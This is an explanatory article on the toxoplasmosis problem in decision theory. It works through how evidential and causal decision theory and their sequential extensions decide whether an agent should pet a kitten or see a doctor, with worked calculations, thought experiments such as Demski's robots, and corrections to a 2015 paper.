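# The toxoplasmosis problem in sequential causal and evidential decision theory

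## What is the toxoplasmosis problem, and should the agent pet the kitten?

The toxoplasmosis problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the facts. In it, a parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and harmless, but people with the parasite pet kittens more often than healthy people do, so petting the kitten is some evidence that the agent has the parasite. The puzzle is whether the agent should treat that evidence as a reason not to pet the kitten.

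Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree about whether to pet the kitten. An EDT agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so it refrains because petting would be bad news. A CDT agent chooses the action whose causal effects are best in expectation, and it pets the kitten because petting cannot give anyone the parasite. Writers mostly use the problem against EDT, since refraining looks like giving up a pleasure to avoid a piece of evidence, without making the illness any less likely.

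The puzzle predates the kitten version by decades. Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, recounts how tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to the link between smoking and cancer by suggesting that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. The companies assumed that anyone who believed this would carry on smoking. An EDT agent would quit, because smoking would still be a sign of the gene. Philosophers call this case the smoking lesion. In a similar case from 1978, Solomon's problem, a king considers taking another man's wife, which would be a sign but not a cause of a coming revolt. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, replaced the smoking story with one about a parasite, in which the act is "adoring cats". Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision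 Theory*, took the parasite from Altair and made the act petting a kitten. They all dropped the smoking version because everybody now knows that smoking causes lung cancer, which makes it hard to consult one's intuitions about a world where it doesn't.

The parasite is real, but its effect on human preferences is doubtful. Flegr, Lenochová and colleagues found in *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* (2011) that infected men rated the smell of cat urine as more pleasant than uninfected men did, while infected women rated it as less pleasant than uninfected women did. Flegr, Milinski and colleagues found the reverse in both sexes in *Latent toxoplasmosis and olfactory functions of Rh positive and Rh negative subjects* (2018).

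### The model and the arithmetic

Everitt and colleagues describe a single decision with three variables. The hidden state s is a fact that the agent cannot observe when it chooses, here whether it has the parasite. The action a is petting or refraining. The percept e is what the agent observes afterwards, and it carries the utility. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, links the three. One arrow goes from the hidden state to the action, because infection makes petting likelier. Two more go to the percept, from the hidden state and from the action. The agent's beliefs about all this form its environment model, written μ, which factors along the arrows:

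μ(s, a, e) = μ(s) · μ(a | s) · μ(e | s, a)

The middle factor is the odd one. It is a belief that the agent holds about its own behaviour.

The classical rule of expected utility, which goes back to Leonard Savage, needs a probability for each percept under each action. With a hidden state that influences both, there are two candidates for that probability. The EDT agent treats the action as something it has observed, and conditions on it:

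μ(e | a) = Σₛ μ(e | s, a) · μ(s | a)

The CDT agent uses Judea Pearl's do-operator, which sets a variable from outside and so removes the influence of its usual causes. In the formula, do(a) deletes the factor μ(a | s). In the graph, it deletes the arrow from the parasite to the petting. What remains is:

μ(e | do(a)) = Σₛ μ(e | s, a) · μ(s)

Only the last term differs, because the EDT agent updates its belief about the parasite on the action it is considering, while the CDT agent keeps the belief it already had. A defender of CDT will say that an act under the agent's direct control should not change its beliefs about things the act cannot affect. A defender of EDT will answer that if infected and healthy agents pet at different rates, petting is evidence about infection, whatever the causal relationship between them.

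In the numbers of Everitt and colleagues, the prior probability of infection is 0.5. An infected agent pets with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting is worth +1, illness costs 10, and the two add up, so an infected agent that pets gets −9. By Bayes' rule the probability of infection given petting is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.2 after refraining. The expected utilities follow:

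| Theory | Pet | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 |
| CDT | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

An EDT agent would refrain from petting the kitten even if the correlation were much weaker than this. Altair shows that, in general, the agent pets if and only if the value of petting divided by the disutility of illness exceeds the probability of illness given petting minus the probability given refraining. Here the ratio is 1/10. If the correlation is symmetric, so that the probability of infection is q after petting and 1 − q after refraining, the difference is 2q − 1, and the agent refrains once q exceeds 0.55, only slightly above the 0.5 that would mean no correlation.

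The EDT verdict also depends on the prior probability of infection. With petting rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the EDT agent pets if the prior is below about 3% or above about 97%. At these extremes it is already nearly sure whether it is infected, so petting changes that probability too little to outweigh the benefit. The CDT agent pets at any prior p, because petting is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10p, a difference of exactly 1.

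Everitt and colleagues introduced the toxoplasmosis problem to counter the impression, which Newcomb's problem can give, that EDT is simply the better theory. In Newcomb's problem, published by Robert Nozick in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take one box, and left it empty if it predicted two. Taking one box is evidence that the million is there, so the EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The CDT agent takes both, because the choice can't change the contents and the second box adds $1,000 either way. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Many philosophers still defend two-boxing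 (in a 2009 survey, 31.4% favoured it and 21.3% favoured one-boxing). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports their usual answer, that this is an unusual case which rewards irrationality. Judged by payoffs alone, however, EDT agents do better than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem and worse in the toxoplasmosis problem.

That last claim holds even though the average petter in the model gets −7 and the average refrainer −2. The gap is due to infection, which does not depend on the theory an agent follows. If half the agents in a group are infected, they average −4 when they all follow CDT and −5 when they all follow EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box do depend on the theory, because the predictor forecasts what the theory will lead the agent to do. In *Toxoplasmosis dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2016) illustrates the difference by asking what agents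 would commit to in advance. Followers of both theories would commit to one-boxing, though CDT agents would do so only if they could commit before the prediction. Both would also commit to petting, if the average person likes to pet. Petting that follows from an earlier commitment is no longer evidence of infection.

### Would an EDT agent really refrain?

So far the argument has accepted the EDT verdict without questioning it. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) uses the smoking lesion as its example of a problem where CDT does better, and adds that a formal model makes explicit the assumptions that produce the disagreement. One assumption in the kitten problem is that the agent learns nothing about whether it is infected until it acts.

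Ellery Eells attacked this kind of assumption in the early 1980s with what philosophers now call the tickle defence. Suppose the parasite works by producing an urge to pet, and the agent notices the urge. The urge is evidence of infection, but once the agent knows about it, petting provides no further evidence. In the technical phrase, the urge screens off the infection from the act. If an agent feels the urge and for that reason alone puts its chance of infection at 0.8, petting is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and refraining is worth −8. If an agent feels no urge and puts its chance at 0.2, petting is worth −1 and refraining is worth −2. The EDT agent pets in both cases.

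The defence requires an agent that acts on its beliefs and desires and knows what they are. David Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and that a theory of rational choice should apply to them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know its beliefs and desires but be unsure how they produce its choice, so the choice can still surprise it. Eells developed a dynamic version of the defence in response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel replied that the new version does not make the theories agree in every problem, and that even where EDT then recommends the right choice, it does so for the wrong reasons.

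Introspection also affects what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Eells held that an agent which knows its own beliefs and desires will take both boxes under EDT, because the predictor bases its forecast on those same beliefs and desires. Anyone who wants EDT to pet the kitten and also collect the million must explain why introspection removes the evidential link between the act and the parasite but not the one between the act and the prediction. One possible explanation is that the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. It is less obvious that the agent is better informed when the link comes from a parasite than when it comes from a predictor.

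In Everitt and colleagues' model, the parasite affects the act directly, with no urge, or "tickle", in between, and the agent by definition cannot observe the hidden state when it chooses. The tickle defence is therefore an objection to how well the model represents agents with urges, and it does not show that the values −7 and −2 are wrong.

Demski (2017), in the essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, considers the original problem ill-posed for another reason. Its description has people with the lesion smoking more often. But agents known to follow EDT would all abstain, lesion or no lesion, and their abstaining would reveal nothing. Carry this over to the kitten, and the figures 0.8 and 0.2 must describe some other population. Among flawless EDT agents nobody pets, so the probability of infection given petting is zero divided by zero. (Everitt and colleagues keep it defined by requiring the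 model to give every action a positive probability.)

Whether this helps EDT depends on what the agent would conclude if it did pet. If EDT agents could pet only through a random slip, equally common in the infected and the healthy, then petting is not evidence of infection. Petting is worth −4 and refraining −5, as under CDT, so the EDT agent pets after all. Alternatively, an EDT agent that learned it had petted might conclude that such agents sometimes pet like everyone else, and raise its estimate of infection. Yudkowsky argues along this second line. Refraining now leaves the probability of infection at the base rate of 0.5 and is worth −5. If petting still raises the probability to 0.8, petting is worth −7, so the agent still refrains, but by a margin of 2 instead of 5. The problem statement doesn't settle which of these is right, and that seems to be what gives the charge its force.

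### Robots that cannot inspect their own preferences

Demski then tries to repair the problem with agents that follow EDT but whose choices still carry information. Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10. The other half value it at −1 because of the expense. All of them value destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this but have no access to the list.

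| Robot and action | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots' design blocks the tickle defence. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that chooses its actions. The choosing module uses the robot's utility function, but the belief module has no information about that function and cannot observe the calculation. The robot can therefore act on its preferences without knowing what they are, and its actions are its only evidence about them.

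Suppose every robot also smokes by accident with some tiny probability ε, and the robots that dislike smoking never smoke otherwise. If the smoke-lovers also smoked only by accident, smoking would carry no information, so each smoke-lover would choose to smoke for the +10. If they all smoked deliberately, smoking would indicate that a robot was doomed, so they would all stop. They therefore smoke slightly more often than ε, at the rate that makes smoking and abstaining equally good. A commenter on the essay calculated that when a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers, with n below 0.9, this rate is (1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)) times ε, or 1.5 times ε for equal numbers. In that case, a robot that smokes is a smoke-lover with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. Abstaining, which nearly all robots do, leaves the probability at 0.5 and is also worth −50. The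 difference in probability is 0.1, the same as Altair's threshold, because the ratio of +10 to −100 is the same as the ratio of the kitten's value to the illness's.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT reasons that smoking does not add its number to the hunter's list. It values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. The hunter destroys smoke-lovers whichever theory they follow, but those that follow EDT almost always abstain. According to Demski, having the robot commit to a policy at the outset does not help, because there is no earlier point at which it would know less and see the choice differently.

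Demski tentatively suggests that CDT and EDT might coincide for an ideal agent, which could condition on everything that feeds into its decision. A real agent often cannot do this, and CDT would then correct the resulting error by cutting the links that full self-knowledge would have screened off. Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, but says they are not an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time, nor a bad picture of how little people know about their own values.

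Another commenter used the same kind of robot to argue against CDT. A smoke-lover gets +10 if it smokes and the hunter destroys it, and −90 if it smokes and survives, because smoking makes it very sick later. The other robots get −100 from smoking either way, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot. A smoke-loving EDT robot reasons that no robot of the other type would ever smoke, so if it smokes, it is certainly a smoke-lover, the hunter will certainly come, and smoking is worth about +10. It correctly concludes that it should smoke. A smoke-loving CDT robot keeps its prior of one half that the hunter will come, computes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. CDT does worse here even though its causal graph is correct.

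One reply defended the CDT robot with a story about a magic sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. In a society with many evil people, someone who cannot tell which kind they are is wise to leave the sword alone. On this view, the EDT robot benefits from side information that the problem was meant to withhold. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the robot does know its own choice, and Demski accepted the counterexample as an excellent one. Demski then proposed a hybrid rule that updates on each action and picks the one that most improves on its alternative given that update. This rule failed on the same case because, with equal numbers of the two types, it assigns a gain of at least 40 to abstaining and only 10 to smoking.

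The commenter who devised the counterexample attributed the problem to how the robots calculate expected utility. A smoke-loving robot allows for the possibility that it is the other type, but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. If each robot instead evaluated each possibility with the utilities it would have if that possibility were true, both types would compute the same values, act alike and learn nothing about their type from acting, so EDT and CDT would agree. In Demski's original case, both types would smoke, because smoking would have an expected utility of −45.5 and not smoking −50. If that diagnosis is right, we learn more from the counterexample about a faulty robot design than about either theory. The diagnosis does not apply to the kitten problem as Everitt and colleagues set it up, because petting is worth +1 to infected and healthy agents alike, and the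 EDT agent still refrains.

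## How do the two theories extend to an agent that acts repeatedly?

An agent that acts repeatedly, unlike one that acts only once, must decide what its earlier actions reveal about it. If it petted a kitten yesterday, it must decide today whether to count that as evidence of infection, and when it made its plans yesterday, it had to anticipate that decision. Everitt and colleagues extended EDT and CDT to such agents and concluded that EDT has two natural extensions while CDT has only one. The conclusion about CDT is doubtful because SCDT, the extension they define, stops petting the kitten if the illness arrives a little later.

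### The embedded agent

Most AI research treats the agent as separate from its environment, so that the agent influences the world only through its actions and the world contains no other information about the agent. This holds for a chess program, but not for a space probe that has to check and repair itself, or for an agent that meets others running the same code. An embedded agent (called "physicalistic" in the 2015 paper) is part of its environment and models itself as such.

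At each time step the agent chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which carries a utility u(e). Let h stand for the history, meaning all the actions and percepts before the current step. The hidden state s can influence every action and every percept, and each action and percept can influence everything after it. The agent's environment model is the one-shot model repeated, so for two steps it reads:

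μ(s, a₁, e₁, a₂, e₂) = μ(s) · μ(a₁ | s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(a₂ | s, a₁, e₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂)

The agent cares about the sum of its utilities over its lifetime. This lifetime is fixed at m steps, which keeps the sum finite.

Everitt and colleagues also require the model to be action-positive, meaning that each action has a probability above zero in every hidden state and after every history possible in that state. Otherwise the agent could not condition on an action it was certain never to take, the difficulty that arose with flawless EDT agents that never pet. This also means that no action can prove the agent infected or healthy, because an agent of either kind might have taken it.

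This requirement seems at odds with the agent's policy, the rule that gives its next action for every possible history. The policy is deterministic, so it fixes which action the agent will take, yet the agent's model gives the other actions some probability. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch because the model is a belief that the agent holds, not the process that generates the actual history. In the code that accompanies the paper, Leike and Everitt add that an agent that knew which action it was going to take could decide to take a different one, which is a contradiction.

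*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) imposes a similar condition, called a "grain of uncertainty". An agent can satisfy it by including, among its hypotheses about the world, one in which everything happens at random. This is an easy way to keep the formulas defined, but as with the robots that sometimes smoke by accident, very small probabilities can then determine what an unlikely action indicates.

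### Plans that the agent will carry out

An agent is time consistent if it later does what it earlier planned to do. If an agent plans to leave a kitten alone but pets it when they meet, it planned badly, because it wrongly predicted its own action. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead evaluates a different stretch of the future each time it plans, so it may change its mind. This moving horizon is one cause of time inconsistency, and a fixed lifetime removes it.

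To ensure time consistency, Everitt and colleagues also define values recursively. Let V(h, a) be the utility the agent expects over the rest of its life if it takes action a after history h and then follows its policy π. The policy is optimal and time consistent if, after every history h, π(h) is the action with the highest V(h, a). Since V is zero once the agent's lifetime is over, one can find the best last action for each history, then the best action before it given that choice, and so on back to the start.

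In all three sequential theories, the value has the same form:

V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with the policy after percept e. The theories differ in the probability P(e) that they assign to the next percept:

| Theory | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) | μ(e given h, a) |
| Sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) | μ(e given h, a and the policy π from the next step to step m) |
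| Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) | μ(e given h, do(a)) |

An SAEDT agent treats its next action (in the paper's words, "what I do next") as evidence. An SPEDT agent treats its whole future policy ("the kind of agent I am") as evidence. To condition on a policy, it considers only histories in which it follows that policy from now until the end of its life. Over a finite lifetime, these histories have a positive total probability. When only one action remains, SAEDT and SPEDT coincide, because there is no later policy to condition on. An SCDT agent treats its next action as an intervention.

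The two evidential theories assign different values to the same policy in a variant of Newcomb's problem. The agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and agents are equally likely to look whether the box is full or empty. Suppose the agent's policy is to look and then take only the opaque box, whatever is in it. Looking is no evidence about the contents, so under SAEDT the box is full with probability 0.5 and the policy is worth $500,000. Under SPEDT the evidence is the whole policy, which is a one-boxer's, so the box is full with probability 0.99 and the policy is worth $990,000.

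The SPEDT agent still can't adopt this policy because it is not time consistent. Once the agent has seen the contents, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under either theory. Both evidential agents therefore choose not to look, take one box and expect $990,000. The SCDT agent takes both boxes and is indifferent about looking, since it expects $501,000 either way.

### Why CDT seems to have only one extension

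If EDT splits into a version for actions and a version for policies, one would expect CDT to do the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that it does not (their Proposition 7). Suppose the agent intervenes on all its remaining actions and not only on the next one. This deletes the factors for those actions from the model and leaves:

Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a) · (the probabilities of all later percepts)

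The probabilities of the later percepts add up to one, leaving the prediction that the agent gets by intervening on the next action alone. Replacing the action with the policy in SCDT's formula therefore changes nothing, because a future intervention provides no evidence about the present.

Their Proposition 10 identifies where SAEDT and SCDT part ways. Each prediction is an average over hidden states:

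SAEDT: μ(e | h, a) = Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)

SCDT: μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

As in the one-shot case, the two theories differ only in the probability they assign to each hidden state, so they make the same predictions when only one hidden state is possible.

SPEDT can differ from the other two theories even when there is only one hidden state. For example, a kitten might be equally likely to purr or hiss, and the agent might pet a purring kitten with probability 0.9 and a hissing one with probability 0.1. An SPEDT agent whose policy is to pet in either case puts the probability of purring at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, while the other two theories leave it at 0.5. Everitt and colleagues discuss a related worry, that an SPEDT agent could make rain less likely by planning to do improbable things if it rains. They reply that most such policies are not time consistent,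 because the improbable action would usually not be the best one when the rain came. This reply does not apply to the kitten example if petting is the best response to both purring and hissing.

Proposition 10 also implies that SCDT is sensitive to a modelling choice. One can convert any model into another that merges all the hidden states into one and treats the uncertainty as chance in the environment. In the one-shot kitten problem, the merged model would give illness a probability of 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after refraining. Merging leaves every probability that the agent could check by observation unchanged. SAEDT and SPEDT use only those probabilities, so their verdicts stay the same. But SCDT now agrees with SAEDT and refrains, because it values petting at −7 and refraining at −2.

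A defender of CDT can reply that the merged model is wrong. With infection gone from the hidden state, the only arrow into the illness comes from the petting, so the model implies that petting makes people ill. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing which variables cause which, not just their probabilities. That seems right, and it makes CDT's sensitivity to the choice of model less of a defect. The sensitivity is still a practical difficulty for an agent that has to learn its model by observation, because it could not tell from observation which of the two models to use. Everitt and colleagues regard it as an open question how a modeller should divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance.

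### The same kitten, with a delayed illness

Proposition 7 concerns the prediction of the next percept. The value of a policy also depends on later percepts, and SCDT has a problem with these. Suppose the agent is handed the kitten at step 1 and gets an immediate reward of +1 for petting it. If the agent is ill, it feels the illness only at step 2, after an idle action that has no effect and is equally likely in both hidden states. The prior of 0.5, the petting rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and the penalty of 10 for illness are the same as in the one-shot problem.

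At step 1, the SCDT agent intervenes on the petting, which gives it +1 for certain. It then adds the value of step 2, calculated from the history h, "petted, received +1". SCDT treats h, including the petting, as ordinary evidence. The probability of infection given that history is 0.8, so step 2 is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8. If the agent refrains, the probability is 0.2 and step 2 is worth −2. If the agent instead intervened on the whole plan and kept the prior at 0.5, step 2 would be worth −5 in both cases.

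| Rule | Pet | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| SCDT as defined | 1 − 8 = −7 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Intervention on the whole plan | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

So the SCDT agent refrains. Its values are the same as the EDT agent's in the one-shot problem, and only the timing of the illness has changed.

The paper and its code both support this reading of the definition. The paper states that for all its embedded agents, "past actions constitute evidence about the hidden state". In Leike and Everitt's code, the SCDT function weights each hidden state at the second step by how likely the first action was in that state. The paper's three sequential examples (looking into the box, signing a contract before Newcomb's problem, and visiting a doctor) could not have revealed the consequence, because the first action in each is equally likely in every hidden state and so is not evidence about the hidden state.

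The calculation uses two different probabilities of infection. When the agent considers petting at step 1, it assigns infection a probability of 0.5. It also knows that it will assign 0.8 one step later, even though the only percept in between, the pleasure of petting, is the same for infected and healthy agents.

The oddity is plainer if the agent learns from a test at step 1 whether it is infected but can do nothing about it. An infected agent then expects −10 at step 2 and a healthy one expects 0, whether or not it petted the kitten, and SCDT weights these cases by their prior probabilities. Petting is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and refraining is worth −5, so the agent pets the kitten. An SCDT agent's choice can therefore depend on whether it will receive information it cannot use.

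Philosophers have found a similar effect in versions of CDT that rely on counterfactuals, such as "if I petted the kitten, I would fall ill". Andy Egan proposed that an agent should evaluate an act using the causal beliefs it will have after performing it. Fusco shows in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that, on the standard accounts of counterfactuals, this proposal turns CDT into EDT. Once the agent has petted the kitten, "if I petted the kitten, I would fall ill" is true exactly when the agent falls ill, so the probability of the counterfactual given the act equals the probability of illness given the act. SCDT treats every utility that arrives after the next percept in a similar way.

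### Is there another causal extension?

The standard method in causal inference is to intervene on the whole plan. Pearl and Robins (2013), in *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (first published in 1995), consider a new patient who will receive two doses of a drug at fixed times. In the available records, doctors chose the first dose partly based on an unrecorded medical history. To predict the new patient's survival, Pearl and Robins intervene on both doses and average over the possible medical histories at their ordinary frequencies, without inferring the history from the dose. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (Tian 2012) covers plans in which later actions respond to observations, as an agent's policy does, and also leaves the probabilities of the hidden variables unchanged.

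For an agent that learns as it goes, Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, derive a rule on the same principle. The agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state on its percepts, but not on the actions that led to them:

probability of s ∝ μ(s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂) · …

The factors for the actions are missing. Ortega and Braun compare this to a statistician who generates artificial data from her own model. She would never use those data to update the model, but she can learn from how somebody reacts to them.

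Ortega and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2015 paper, show how an agent can go wrong by treating its own choices as evidence. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize, and the agent has learned to imitate an expert who always knew which. The agent does not know, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its choice as evidence, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, because the expert would have chosen that box only if the prize was there. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it correctly keeps the probability at one half. They also simulated two agents that chose among five slot machines by imitating an expert who favoured the best one. Over three runs of twenty rounds, the agent that treated its past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice, while the agent that treated them as interventions found the best machine each time.

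Meulemans and colleagues describe sequential CDT as updating beliefs on percepts but not on actions, and refer to the 2015 paper for details. Taken literally, this description gives a different rule from SCDT. With the delayed illness, their rule assigns −4 to petting and −5 to not petting, so the agent pets. They built their own agents on SAEDT instead, partly because it allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions.

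There is still a case for SCDT in the kitten problem. In the prize example, the model's action probabilities describe an expert who knew more than the agent, so the agent is plainly mistaken to learn from its own choice. In the kitten problem, the figures 0.8 and 0.2 are supposed to describe the agent itself. If they do, an agent that remembers petting a kitten has real evidence of infection. CDT gives it no reason to ignore evidence about the past, since CDT rules out only using an act as evidence while deciding whether to perform it.

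One could therefore try a compromise, in which the agent treats its past actions as evidence and its planned actions as interventions. This agent pets the kitten when the illness is delayed, and afterwards puts its chance of infection at 0.8. But it is not always time consistent. Suppose that at step 2, before the illness arrives, it can buy a pill that costs 7 and prevents the illness. At step 1, the best plan is to pet and not buy the pill, which is worth 1 − 5 = −4. After petting, however, the agent expects −8 without the pill and −7 with it, so it buys the pill. Judged from step 1, petting and then buying the pill is worth 1 − 7 = −6, which is worse than the −5 from doing neither. If the agent foresees that it will change its mind, it will not pet the kitten.

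An agent that never treats its actions as evidence avoids this. It pets, keeps its probability of infection at 0.5 and does not buy the pill. That is a mistake if the petting rates apply to the agent, because four out of five agents that have petted are then infected and the pill is worth buying. But an agent that follows this rule would pet whether or not it was infected, so the rates do not apply to it and 0.5 is the right estimate.

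Proposition 7 does not settle which of these rules to use, because it does not specify what an action becomes once the agent has taken it. CDT's recommendations also depend on how one divides up a sequence of choices in other problems. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a two-stage version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent first takes one box, takes two or tosses a coin to decide, and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Under one version of CDT, an agent choosing a complete plan must toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, while an agent choosing one step at a time takes one box and bets that the predictor was right.

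## What does each theory do when the agent can see a doctor first?

If the agent can pay a doctor for a guaranteed cure before meeting a kitten, SAEDT and SCDT agents see the doctor and SPEDT agents do not. Everitt and colleagues devised this version to distinguish their two evidential theories, which recommend the same actions in all their other examples. The SPEDT agent skips the doctor because it plans to leave kittens alone and counts that plan as evidence that it is healthy. But its decision also depends on the probability of an action that has no effect.

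### The sequential problem

The prior probability of infection is again 0.5. At step 1, the agent chooses whether to see a doctor. Its model gives each option a probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent is infected, so the choice gives no evidence about infection. Seeing the doctor lowers the agent's utility by 4 and removes any risk of illness.

If the agent skips the doctor, what happens next depends on the hidden state. An infected agent falls ill at once with probability 0.8, which lowers its utility by 10, and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy agent always meets a kitten. At step 2, an agent that has met a kitten either pets it, which raises its utility by 1, or refrains. Infected agents pet at the usual rate of 0.8 and healthy agents at 0.2. An infected agent that is not yet ill falls ill at this step whether or not it pets the kitten.

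Every infected agent that skips the doctor ends up ill. A plan to skip the doctor and refrain from petting has an expected loss of 10 times the probability of illness, so an agent prefers to see the doctor exactly when it puts that probability above 0.4.

### From the kitten back to the doctor

The calculation starts at step 2. Meeting a kitten lowers the probability of infection from 1/2 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6, because all healthy agents meet one but only a fifth of infected agents do.

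An SCDT agent keeps this 1/6 probability of infection whichever action it considers. It values petting at 1/6 × (−9) + 5/6 × 1 = −2/3 and refraining at 1/6 × (−10) = −5/3, so it would pet. The evidential agents also update on the action, so their probability of infection is 4/9 if they pet and 1/21 if they refrain. They value petting at 4/9 × (−9) + 5/9 × 1 = −31/9, or about −3.4, and refraining at 1/21 × (−10) = −10/21, or about −0.5, so both would refrain.

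At step 1, SAEDT and SCDT agents make the same prediction, since skipping the doctor is not evidence of anything. The agent falls ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and meets a kitten with probability 0.6. The best plan without the doctor is then worth:

SAEDT (refrain): 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.29

SCDT (pet): 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−2/3) = −22/5 = −4.4

Both are worse than −4, so both agents see the doctor.

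To evaluate "skip the doctor, then refrain", an SPEDT agent keeps only the histories in which its actions fit that plan. There are three:

| History that fits the plan | Probability |
|---|---|
| Infected, skips the doctor, falls ill at once, takes the planned empty action | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Infected, skips the doctor, meets a kitten, refrains | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01 |
| Healthy, skips the doctor, meets a kitten, refrains | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.20 |

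The first row includes an empty action because the agent must act twice in every history, even if it is already ill. Leike and Everitt give the agent two such actions, each with probability 0.5, and explain in their code that these are "needed to get the history to length 2".

The three probabilities add up to 0.31. Given the plan, the agent falls ill at once with probability 0.10/0.31 = 10/31 and meets a kitten with probability 21/31. The plan is worth 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.55. That is better than −4, so the SPEDT agent skips the doctor.

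The code gives the value of every plan under each theory, including the SCDT values, which the appendix of the 2015 paper leaves out:

| Plan | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Skip the doctor, pet | −91/15 ≈ −6.07 | −131/19 ≈ −6.89 | −22/5 = −4.40 |
| Skip the doctor, refrain | −30/7 ≈ −4.29 | −110/31 ≈ −3.55 | −5 |

The appendix contains two errors. One line gives the SPEDT agent's probability of falling ill immediately as 20/31, but this probability and the kitten's 21/31 must add up to one. The correct figure is 10/31, and the value of −110/31 depends on it. The end of the appendix also says that the SPEDT agent skips the doctor because it "would pet" the kitten, which should be "would not pet".

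Everitt and colleagues summarise the verdicts on the two toxoplasmosis problems as follows:

| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Refrain | Refrain | Pet |
| With a doctor | See the doctor, refrain | Skip the doctor, refrain | See the doctor, pet |

For the agents that see the doctor, "refrain" and "pet" in the second row describe what they would do if they met a kitten. They never meet one, because in this model no kitten appears after the visit.

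The three theories disagree about the doctor only within a narrow range of fees. An SPEDT agent pays up to about 3.55, an SAEDT agent up to about 4.29 and an SCDT agent up to 4.40. It also matters that no kitten appears after the visit. If one were certain to appear, all three agents would pet it, since infection could no longer hurt them. Seeing the doctor would then be worth −4 + 1 = −3, and even the SPEDT agent would go.

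SCDT's problem with delayed illness does not arise here, because skipping the doctor is not evidence of infection. An agent that intervened on its whole plan would get the same values, −4.4 and −5.

### Two ways to take a plan into account

The SAEDT agent's beliefs are inconsistent. At step 1 it puts the probability of infection at 1/2, and it knows that without the doctor every infected agent falls ill. Yet its value of −30/7 for skipping and refraining corresponds to a probability of illness of only 3/7. The difference of 1/14 arises because the agent already knows that it will refrain if it meets a kitten, but its calculation still treats refraining as new evidence against infection, lowering the probability from 1/6 to 1/21.

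An SPEDT agent avoids this by counting its plan as favorable evidence from the start. It assigns infection and illness a probability of 11/31 each, or about 0.35, which is below the 0.4 at which the doctor becomes worth the fee. Everitt and colleagues motivate SPEDT in a similar way, suggesting that SAEDT may fail to use all the information the agent gains by deliberating.

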